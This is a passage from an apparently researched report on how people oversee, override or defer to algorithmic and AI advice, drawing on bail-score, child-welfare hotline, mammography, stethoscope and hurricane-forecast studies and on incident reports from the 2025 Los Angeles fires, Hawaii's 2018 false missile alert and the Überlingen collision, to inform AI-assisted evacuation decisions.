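Suppose a stated probability of 30% makes 10% of the remaining residents leave at each update. After one update 10% have left, and after six, 47%. If earlier false alarms have halved the response to 5%, only 26% have left after six updates. These figures are invented, and they overstate the effect of repeated warnings, because the people still at home after five warnings are probably the hardest to persuade. Even so, if an official tells residents nothing until the forecast is more certain, they lose several chances to act.

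Repeated false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes experiments in which volunteers expected an electric shock, the experimenter cancelled it, and a second threat then produced a weaker fear response. The volunteers believed that something unpleasant would happen to them, which has been true in few later simulations.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), players acted as the person in charge, deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads based on a temperature forecast and a decision aid's recommendation. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost much more. Decisions were worst when the aid gave very many or very few false alarms, but reducing false alarms slightly made no reliable difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both the decisions and the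 players' willingness to follow the aid. That is encouraging for evacuation, where officials can't avoid most false alarms but can ask for a probability with each warning. However, the game did not include residents, who in a real town would remember past false alarms.

### How close a simulation can come

Realism is hard to achieve because ethics reviewers rightly do not let researchers put anyone in danger, and because participants know they are in a study. Wagner says that word of a fake fire spreads quickly around a university, so researchers have to finish within a few days and nights. His group later turned to virtual reality as a compromise. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the effects of the type of emergency and of people's general attitudes to automation remain speculative.

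None of these participants had to live with an irreversible choice either. The pilots announced an airport but did not have to fly there, and the people controlling the drone could take back an order to fire. An official who has put thousands of cars on the road can't easily call them back, and will have to answer for the decision in public. That could make the official more careful than the participants were, but it could also make following the AI more attractive, because the official could defend the decision by saying that the system recommended it.

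In the fire experiments, mazes and evacuation games, participants act as evacuees, who choose a route for themselves in seconds, whereas an official decides for others and usually has more time. In *Strike Probability Judgments and Protective Action Recommendations in a Dynamic Hurricane Tracking Task*, Wu, Lindell and Prater (2015) simulated the official's role by having students follow simulated hurricanes and recommend protective actions. But students lack an experienced official's knowledge of the roads, the residents and recent fires. For now, the pilots are the best guide to how an expert in charge might behave, although there were only eight in each group.

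A more conclusive test would need many more people. Suppose officials miss a fault in a forecast 25% of the time without an AI recommendation and 50% of the time with one. A study would need nearly 60 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because so many local agencies are run by one person or fewer, researchers would have to recruit from dozens of counties.

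## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Courts, hospitals and weather offices already make thousands of decisions a year with the help of risk scores, AI alerts and computer forecasts. Their records cover far more cases than any simulation and involve real defendants, patients and storms. But a record usually shows only what happened after the decision someone made, not what would have happened after a different one.

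### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a risk score recommends releasing a defendant until trial, but the judge orders jail. The defendant might have committed no crime if released, so nobody can tell from court records whether the judge was too harsh in overruling the score. If the score recommends jail and the judge orders release, the records usually show within months whether the judge was too lenient.

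Researchers can't solve this by leaving out the jailed defendants, because judges try to jail the most dangerous ones. Among defendants with low scores, those whom judges released were probably safer than those they jailed. Using the score to release all of them would therefore look safer than it is.

Chance sometimes supplies the missing outcomes. Many courts assign cases by rota, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The lenient judges' cases then show what would have happened to some of the people whom strict judges jailed. A software fault can put wrong advice into real cases, which would be unethical to do on purpose. When a system is introduced in stages, offices still waiting for it can be compared with those that have it. *Augmentation or erosion*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial that introduced an AI system in stages at four stroke centres.

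Evacuations hide less, because everyone learns whether the fire arrived, though not how many people would have died under the other decision.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

The most careful study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A simple points system rated each defendant's risk of failing to appear in court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

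A judge may overrule the score only because they want to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in values. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score set to release the same share of defendants as the judge. If the defendants the judge released got into more trouble than those the score would have released, the judge was worse at predicting who was dangerous.

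An invented example shows how they filled in the missing outcomes. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and we want to know what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. No judge releases everyone in that low-score group. But when judges release 80% of the group, 14% of those released get into trouble, and when judges release 90%, 15% do. Since the rota gives every judge similar defendants, releasing the whole group would probably lead to about 16% getting into trouble. If 18% of the people our judge released got into trouble, the judge's overrides added two percentage points.

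In the real data, overrides added 2.4 points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Without the rota, the records would have shown only that the share of judges who did worse was somewhere between 0% and 98%.

Good and bad judges overruled the score about equally often and for seemingly similar defendants, so an override rate is a poor measure of an overseer's skill. They differed in how they used information that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release,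 they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results. An official might likewise order an evacuation too readily in the weeks after a disaster nearby.

These judges had little chance to get information that the score didn't use. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study also counts arrests, and some people commit crimes without being arrested. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on the police.

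### When a recommendation provides cover

Adding a recommendation to a prediction can change the decisions people make. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions in which judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The predictions of risk did not change, according to *Who decides?*, Camner McKay's (2025) account of the research.

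Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. A judge who follows a tool's advice to release someone can put some of the blame on the tool if that person commits a crime.

Evidence from elections gives some support to this explanation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a tool's advice to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. The share of defendants who got into trouble hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the tool more without noticeably improving their decisions.

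### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

People sometimes correct a faulty tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-welfare hotline a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score, based on county records, estimated how likely a child was to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Staff decided whether to investigate, but needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call if the predicted risk of removal was among the highest.

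The county later discovered that the software had been reading some records as zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that belonged in the highest-risk group about equally often whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations suggest that staff were right. In the same range of displayed scores, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been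 too low, and after 15% of the others.

Staff found it harder to disregard scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as highest-risk, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They investigated about 45% of calls overall, so the mistaken marks probably led to some unnecessary investigations, although these calls may also have been riskier than average. In an evacuation, it would be better to err on the high side, because a forecast that is too low can lead to deaths.

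De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the working conditions. Staff had heard the call, which the software had no access to, and they could look up the family's history in the original records, where the zeros did not appear. They had also learned the job before the score existed. They seem to have corrected individual scores without realising that the software was broken, so they protected the children in those cases but did not get the fault fixed.

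### When discretion helps

The hotline and bail studies measured different things, so their findings about human judgment conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff moved towards the correct score when the screen showed a wrong one, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges did better than a score that was working properly. The hotline staff might not have done better than a working score. They dropped about a third of the calls marked as highest-risk, and nobody knows how many of those children later came to harm.

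An overseer can therefore be worth having in case the tool fails, yet do harm while it works. If overrides cause 2.4 extra cases of harm per 100 decisions while a tool works, and prevent 20 while it is broken, keeping the overseer reduces harm overall only if the tool is broken more than about 11% of the time. Few agencies would keep using a tool that failed so often. The overseer does much less harm while the tool works if they intervene only on information that the tool lacks, such as a call from the ridge crew.

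An organisation can discourage people from intervening. In June 2017, a risk tool used in US immigration detention stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers then overruled recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, even though the tool made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers who chose release. A second reviewer can undo justified overrides as well as catch careless ones.

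People who use AI advice may also lose skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had never worked without the score would do as well, and a colonoscopy study cited in *Augmentation or erosion* gives some reason to doubt it. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use at their clinics and 22.4% of the time afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

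### Swedish mammograms

A randomised trial avoids the missing outcome by comparing whole groups. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report one such trial, of about 106,000 Swedish women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half the women, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice. For the others, an AI system first rated the risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

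Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which researchers followed women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and false alarms were equally rare in both. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
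|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found in the AI group would probably otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding them early may save lives, but treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble harms the patient. The fall in cancers found between screenings, from 93 to 82, could easily be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

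This is still the best evidence here that AI can improve a high-stakes service in everyday use. It shows that the whole arrangement worked, including the decision to give risky images more human attention, but not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

A laboratory test had the opposite result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which radiologists reread 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it. During ordinary screening, radiologists had found only 61% of the same cancers. Because cancer was so common in the study, readers raised far more alarms than usual. The AI, which its developers had tuned for ordinary screening, brought their alarm rate closer to normal and cut false alarms by more than half. A test of emergency officials could be misleading in a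 similar way if half the fires in its exercises reached the town.

### British stethoscopes

Advice can't help people who don't use it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports on TRICORDER, a trial in 205 British general practices. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to receive an electronic stethoscope that uses AI to check for heart failure and two other heart conditions. After a year, these practices had diagnosed no more heart failure than the rest. The estimated difference was 6% fewer diagnoses, with a plausible range from 14% fewer to 2% more.

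The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, published before the full results, reported that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it. Kelshiker told Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with electronic patient records. Two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure did not have the condition.

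The foundation's article led with the more exciting finding that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients elsewhere. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and the researchers could match only about half of those patients to their records.

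The main result is another reason for doubt. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, or fewer than 2 per 100. If the patients examined had only average risk, doubling their diagnoses would have raised the total by less than 2%, too little for the trial to detect. But doctors were meant to use the device on people with symptoms such as breathlessness. If these patients had five times the average risk, doubling their diagnoses would have raised the total by about 9%, well outside the plausible range. Low use therefore explains much of the disappointing result, but the device probably also helped less than the headline suggested.

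AI advice has done better when doctors don't have to do extra work to get it. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled three randomised trials in which software checked heart tracings for signs of a weak heart and sent the result to the doctor. New diagnoses rose by 36%. But convenience was not enough in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, where software that flagged possible dementia from patients' records did not increase diagnoses by itself. Diagnoses rose when patients also filled in a questionnaire, perhaps because their answers gave doctors something more specific to discuss than a computer's flag.

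A county that buys a fire forecasting system could have the same trouble as the British practices. If an official has to log in to a separate program while the phones are ringing, the accuracy of the forecasts may hardly matter.

### What forecasters add to AI weather models

Weather forecasts can always be checked against what happened, because predicting a hurricane's path doesn't change it. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours and later compares its error with the errors of the computer models. In 2025 its forecasters used AI models in live operations for the first time.

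Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report* that official forecasts of storm tracks in the Atlantic beat nearly every model, but Google DeepMind's AI was slightly better up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the AI was better from two to five days ahead. The gap had grown by early September 2026, when the AI's five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

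The forecasters could usually see the AI's forecast before they wrote their own, so at those ranges they would have predicted storms' positions more accurately by copying it. The centre's science officer says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, but the centre's own figures for 2025 contradict that for storm tracks.

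Forecasters compare better with the models when predicting how strong a storm will become. Their Atlantic wind speed forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's. They also caught more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did between 2023 and 2025, although DeepMind's model was available for only part of that time. When a storm strengthens suddenly, people who planned to stay may need to evacuate.

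Forecasters also know which parts of a model's output to ignore. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European weather centre's AI predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but showed no skill in predicting their strength. A forecaster who knew this could use its track and discard its wind speeds. This requires only a record of the model's past errors, not guesses about which individual forecasts are wrong.

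Forecasters give up some accuracy to keep their predictions steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest errors overall but jumped back and forth, while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Evacuation orders need to be steady because an official can't keep sending people out and calling them back. If the forecast risk went from 4% to 7%, then 3%, then 8%, an official with a 5% threshold would order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Smoothing could prevent this but make the forecast less accurate. The official could instead keep the most accurate forecast and set a stricter rule for cancelling an order than for giving it.

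In 2025, the centre's forecasters also gave hundreds of estimates of the chance that a patch of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical storm or depression. Their two-day estimates were generally well calibrated, but when they gave a seven-day chance of between 10% and 30%, storms formed more often than forecast. Even experts with constant feedback may therefore need to adjust estimates in this range upwards, which matters because evacuation thresholds can fall in or below it.

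### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so tornadoes are a good test of whether people stop heeding warnings that are often wrong. Simmons and Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm rates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. They estimated that warning more readily would not reduce casualties overall, because the extra false alarms would harm about as many people as the earlier warnings would save.

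Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* described this trade-off after the deadly 2011 season. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings had been false, and a local forecaster was sure this had caused deaths.

Other studies find less cause for concern. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concluded that worries about false alarms making the public complacent may be overblown. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time.

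The tornado deaths are in one way better evidence than the surveys, because people may say they would respond to a warning and then stay where they are. But nobody assigned false-alarm rates at random, so areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing, terrain or the quality of local forecasting, and statistical adjustments can miss some of these differences. Unlike the surveys, the casualty figures describe whole areas rather than individual people.

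Both findings could also be right, because the hazards differ. A family may have ten minutes to act on a tornado warning and little other information. Before a hurricane, people have days to watch the news and talk to neighbours, so past false alarms matter less. A wildfire could resemble either one. Residents who can see flames will probably leave even if there were false alarms the year before, but for those who get an alert at night before they can smell smoke, the decision depends much more on whether they trust it. A resident of the town of Carnation, where a dam siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, told the science magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

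The loss of trust from false alarms has to be very large before it justifies ignoring an AI's alarms. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 fires, the false alarms make a fifth of residents ignore every order. The total cost of following the alarms rises from 156 to 228 times the cost of one evacuation, but never evacuating costs 400. About two-thirds of residents would have to ignore the orders before following the alarms cost more than never evacuating. A smaller loss of trust could still justify a somewhat higher threshold.

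How officials explain a false alarm may also matter. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism and protect trust, but also notes that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time.

### What a record reveals about one overseer

Records can show whether a group of overseers does better than its tools, but they are much less reliable for identifying which individuals do. On average, each judge in the bail study handled about 600 cases and released roughly 500 people. If 16% of those people got into trouble, chance alone would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4 points by which the average judge fell short of the score. So although Angelova and colleagues could estimate that 10% of judges beat the score, they could not reliably say which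 ones. A single official makes far too few evacuation decisions for such a test.

Agreement with a tool is just as hard to interpret, because a court file doesn't show whether the judge deferred to the score or reached the same conclusion independently. Albright could measure the influence of recommendations only because some cases had none.

A county could learn more from its fires if it recorded the AI's probability and the official's own estimate for each one, including those that led to no evacuation, and compared both with the result. It has to write down both numbers at the time, because an official who learns that the town burned will find it hard to remember having put the risk at 3%.

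Systematic records can also reveal faults in the AI that its users miss. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the model against patients' records, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff had not discovered this in routine use because a doctor sees one alert at a time, and the fault shows only across many patients.

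## Incident reports and surveys from emergency management

When an emergency goes badly wrong, investigators can often establish what each person saw and did, minute by minute. Court and hospital records rarely contain that much detail, so they can show how often people fail to correct errors but not always why.

The failures described here come from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, and a collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. They were failures of software, procedure and organisation, not of modern AI. But in each case somebody had to notice that a plan, an alert or an instruction was wrong and change it in time, as an overseer of AI advice must. Official investigators do not seem to have published a comparable account of any emergency in 2025 or 2026 in which AI advice shaped the decision.

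### The late order for west Altadena

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community in Los Angeles County. Officials issued the first evacuation orders for neighbourhoods east of Lake Avenue at 7:26 p.m., but did not order neighbourhoods west of it to evacuate until 3:25 a.m. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred west of the avenue, according to LAist.

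Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) reconstructs the night of the alerts from phone records, dispatch logs, satellite images and interviews with 14 officials. Fire commanders chose which zones to evacuate. A county emergency management representative at the command post passed their requests to the county's emergency operations centre, where staff sent the alerts.

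Strong winds grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., so the commanders could not see the Eaton Fire in the canyons. When they set the first alert zones, they considered a 1993 fire in the same mountains. That fire had pushed east, and crews had stopped it before it got far into the communities. For several hours the Eaton Fire seemed to be doing the same. Signs of trouble in the west came in while the commanders were busy elsewhere.

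| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire department battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| About midnight | A security supervisor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory warns of a catastrophe if any of four buildings there burns, which occupies the commanders for about two hours |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of the avenue |
| 12:56 a.m. | The operations chief, about a mile east of the avenue, can see no more than 75 yards through the smoke |
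| 1:00 to 2:00 a.m. | Crews deal with about 30 separate building fires, or a new one every two minutes |
| 2:18 a.m. | A chief at the command post overhears on the radio that the fire is moving west, and starts choosing zones to evacuate |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The request reaches the operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | Staff send the orders |
| 5:13 a.m. | Satellite data show the main front one block west of the avenue |

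Citygate concluded that the commanders were not at fault for not ordering an evacuation sooner, because they only learned of the westward spread at 2:18. That is a fair way to judge whether they ignored what they knew, but not whether they should have acted earlier, because an official who evacuates at a 5% or 10% chance that the fire will arrive has to give the order well before knowing that it is coming.

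Suppose the commanders had put the chance of a westward spread at 2%, and a report of a burning building in the west was twice as likely if the spread had begun. Two independent reports would have raised the chance to 7.5%. The real reports may not have been independent. Citygate thinks fallen power lines, or trees and branches falling into the lines, started many of the early fires in Altadena, and one windstorm can start fires this way in many places. Still, the commanders did not need to know where the fire front was to have a reason to order people out.

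Whether the order came in time depends on whether the fire's arrival means the main front or the first house fires. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) points out that the order preceded the main front. The gap was almost two hours. But the first house fire that damage records confirm west of the avenue was at 12:55, two and a half hours before the order, according to an extract from McChrystal Group's review that Los Angeles County published. An AI forecast that counted only the main front could have predicted its arrival correctly without accounting for the houses already burning.

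### A warning that nobody can confirm

Field staff told McChrystal Group that in a phone call shortly before midnight they had suggested evacuating the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada. Staff at the command post did not remember this suggestion. Citygate later found text messages that the operations chief had sent just after the call. The texts listed only two zones, both in Sierra Madre to the east, and officials had already ordered those zones evacuated. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) now includes an amendment stating that the texts do not confirm the suggestion.

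The texts don't disprove it either, because the six-minute call could have covered more than the two messages sent after it. Citygate argues that the caller would have raised the matter again if there had been a misunderstanding. That is plausible, but the caller was also trying to find crews for dozens of fires. If someone objected to the plan that night, there is no record of it that anyone could act on or check.

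Toohey, Castleman and Fry (2025) reported in *Officials knew west Altadena at risk hours earlier* that a state-commissioned review had found the fire was moving towards west Altadena even earlier than previously believed. Citygate could draw on two earlier reviews and still found no failure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowing, because information held by one crew or agency may never reach the person who chooses the zones.

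### What a forecast could have added

Citygate doubts that computer forecasts of the fire's spread would have helped. The models work for burning vegetation but not for streets of houses, and analysts have to correct them regularly with observations, which nobody could collect once the aircraft were grounded. An AI system that relied on the same observations would have had the same problem. It might have kept showing a low risk for west Altadena without indicating that its last good observations of the fire were several hours old.

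Better evidence existed, but the commanders did not have it that night. A National Guard programme called FireGuard was producing satellite heat maps every 15 to 45 minutes, and these show the fire moving west through the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. The fire department has since adopted FireGuard and is testing another satellite service that tracks embers as well as the main fire.

Even after the chief recognised the danger, it took 67 minutes to send the orders. FireRescue1 describes a similar relay in the Palisades Fire, where a representative in the field phoned or texted a colleague who then updated the alert software. Only four staff had training on that software when the fires began. In the noon example, the latest safe time to order an evacuation was two o'clock, so if the alert took 67 minutes to go out, the official would have to decide by 12:53.

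### An alert for one fire that went to the whole county

On 9 January, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near another blaze, the Kenneth Fire. When they sent it at 3:56 p.m., it went to nearly 10 million people across the county.

According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), the software had failed to upload the boundary of the target area to the federal alert network. Genasys, which makes the software, blamed a network disruption. Without a boundary, the alert covered the whole county, and the software did not warn staff that anything was missing. In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) said it knew of no obvious sign of the problem on the screen while staff were preparing the message.

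Staff therefore caught the error only after the public had received it. They cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds, and a corrected message followed 20 minutes later. Checking the screen more carefully would probably not have prevented the mistake, because staff had selected the right area. They needed to see what the federal network had received.

Genasys could not reproduce the fault, so its explanation remains uncertain. The company added a warning that appears when a user is about to alert the entire county. This safeguard only requires detecting that the boundary is missing, so it can work even if the cause is unknown.

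Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days afterwards, so cancelling an alert did not guarantee that residents would stop getting it. The county's letter included an early theory that phone equipment was releasing stored messages as its power returned. Garcia's office later blamed network overload, missing message identifiers and alerts set to last too long.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began a surprise missile drill by phoning the officers who were just starting their shift. MPR News (2018) reported that the message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". It also included the word "exercise", and other officers understood that it was a test, but one officer did not. At 8:07 the agency told the public that a ballistic missile was on its way, according to preliminary findings by the FCC, the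 US communications regulator, reproduced in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018).

The software had asked the officer to confirm the alert. A prompt like this catches accidental clicks, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will confirm. The new prompt in Los Angeles is more useful because it gives staff a fact they may not know. In Hawaii, a colleague who had understood the drill could have told the officer that it was one, but the agency did not require a second officer to approve a missile alert, according to the FCC findings quoted in Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A misunderstanding between the two shift supervisors had also left the drill without enough supervision.

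The agency realised its mistake within minutes and cancelled the alert at 8:12. The cancellation stopped further transmission but did not notify people who had already received the alert. Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii’s False Missile Alert* recounts that the first public correction came on social media 13 minutes after the alert, and that the correction to phones and broadcasters took 38 minutes.

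Staff spent most of those 38 minutes working out how to send a correction. The FCC's chairman said in WEIS Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real* that the agency had no plan for a false alert. Staff had to decide which type of official message they could use, check this with FEMA, and then write the text. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that the delay had made the panic worse.

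Investigators rejected the early explanation that someone had picked the wrong item from a drop-down menu, but their evidence about what the officer believed is limited because the officer refused to cooperate with the FCC. The evidence on safeguards is stronger. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* blamed the false alert on human error combined with inadequate safeguards. The state's own inquiry also blamed poor software design, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

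### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane flying at the same height collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2004), described the sequence to the second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*.

One controller in Zurich was handling both planes while working at two stations and guiding a third aircraft to land. A colleague was on a break, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the equipment, so the controller's screen could not show its usual collision warning and the main phone system was off. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on another radar system and tried repeatedly to phone Zurich, but the backup line did not work.

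Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, an automatic system on board, issued an instruction to climb. TCAS units on nearby aircraft coordinate their instructions, and the cargo plane's unit had issued one to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain was already following the controller, who soon repeated the instruction to descend. Both planes were descending when they collided.

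The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, because nothing on the ground displayed them. The cargo crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not take it in. The Russian crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an extra aid, while guidance from the manufacturer gave TCAS more authority. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

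Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, a similar conflict between TCAS and a controller's instructions nearly caused two airliners to collide in Japan. After Überlingen, the international aviation authority stated explicitly that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

The Russian crew needed to know beforehand which instruction took priority, but that doesn't mean people should generally give way to machines. Giving way to TCAS makes sense because it measures the other aircraft directly, coordinates both crews' manoeuvres and works in seconds. An AI system that recommends waiting for another fire forecast has none of these advantages, and the official may know about a closed bridge that is missing from the system's data.

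### What carries over to AI advice

McChrystal Group also found ambiguous authority in Los Angeles County's policies. This ambiguity would be just as dangerous if an AI system recommended an evacuation and the fire chief recommended waiting, because an official who has to work out during a fire who is in charge has less time to consider the advice.

In all these incidents, the right information existed but did not reach the person who could act on it. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the two planes, satellites could detect the Eaton Fire, and Hawaii's other officers knew they were in a drill. An overseer whose only source is the AI's screen is in a worse position than any of these people, because there may be nobody else trying to reach them. Outside sources, such as a crew on the ridge, help only if the overseer can contact them.

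Time and workload limited everyone involved. If checking a forecast takes a two-minute call and a new building catches fire every two minutes, an official who handles both has no time for anything else. The Zurich controller had to watch two screens, and the Altadena commanders spent part of the night worrying about a laboratory that turned out not to be in imminent danger. An agency may rely on people in these positions to check AI advice when they don't have enough attention to spare for it.

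The false missile alert in Hawaii shows that recognising an error and correcting it are separate tasks. Officials might realise five minutes after an alert goes out that an AI system recommended the wrong zones, then need another half hour to agree on a correction. If the alert was a false alarm, some residents will already be on the road. If it left out a neighbourhood that needed to evacuate, people there will lose half an hour of their time to escape.

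AI errors could also be harder to detect than these errors were. Phones all over Los Angeles buzzed within moments of the mistaken alert, and Hawaii's officers received their own message. A forecast that gives a town a 4% fire risk when it should give 30% looks normal, and the error may go unnoticed until a fire reaches the town.

### What emergency managers say they want

In their workshops for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, Greenberg and Anderson first asked officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns what they found hardest about their work. The most common answer was keeping track of what was happening well enough to make decisions, which the Altadena commanders also struggled with. One rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise", and others feared that misreading an important sign would lead them to act wrongly or fail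 to act.

Such managers understandably want AI to combine reports and predict what will happen next. But software that filters out noise also determines which reports count as noise, so it can leave out important ones. A summary of 30 building fires in an hour could easily omit the one fire on the wrong side of Lake Avenue.

Participants also wanted people to remain accountable for decisions based on AI. They worried that AI would erode the knowledge and experience their work depends on, and some feared they would be unable to understand or challenge actions that others took based on AI. Few expressed much fear of losing their jobs, since most offices have very few staff to replace.

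The experts' priorities looked somewhat different when they discussed how to choose a system. Greenberg and Anderson list 14 criteria in order of how often experts mentioned them. Performance came first and cost second, while the risk of error or misuse came eleventh, behind user support and ease of use for staff. Performance partly covers errors, so the experts were not ignoring them. But an agency could easily ask whether a system has performed well and forget to ask what happens when it is wrong.

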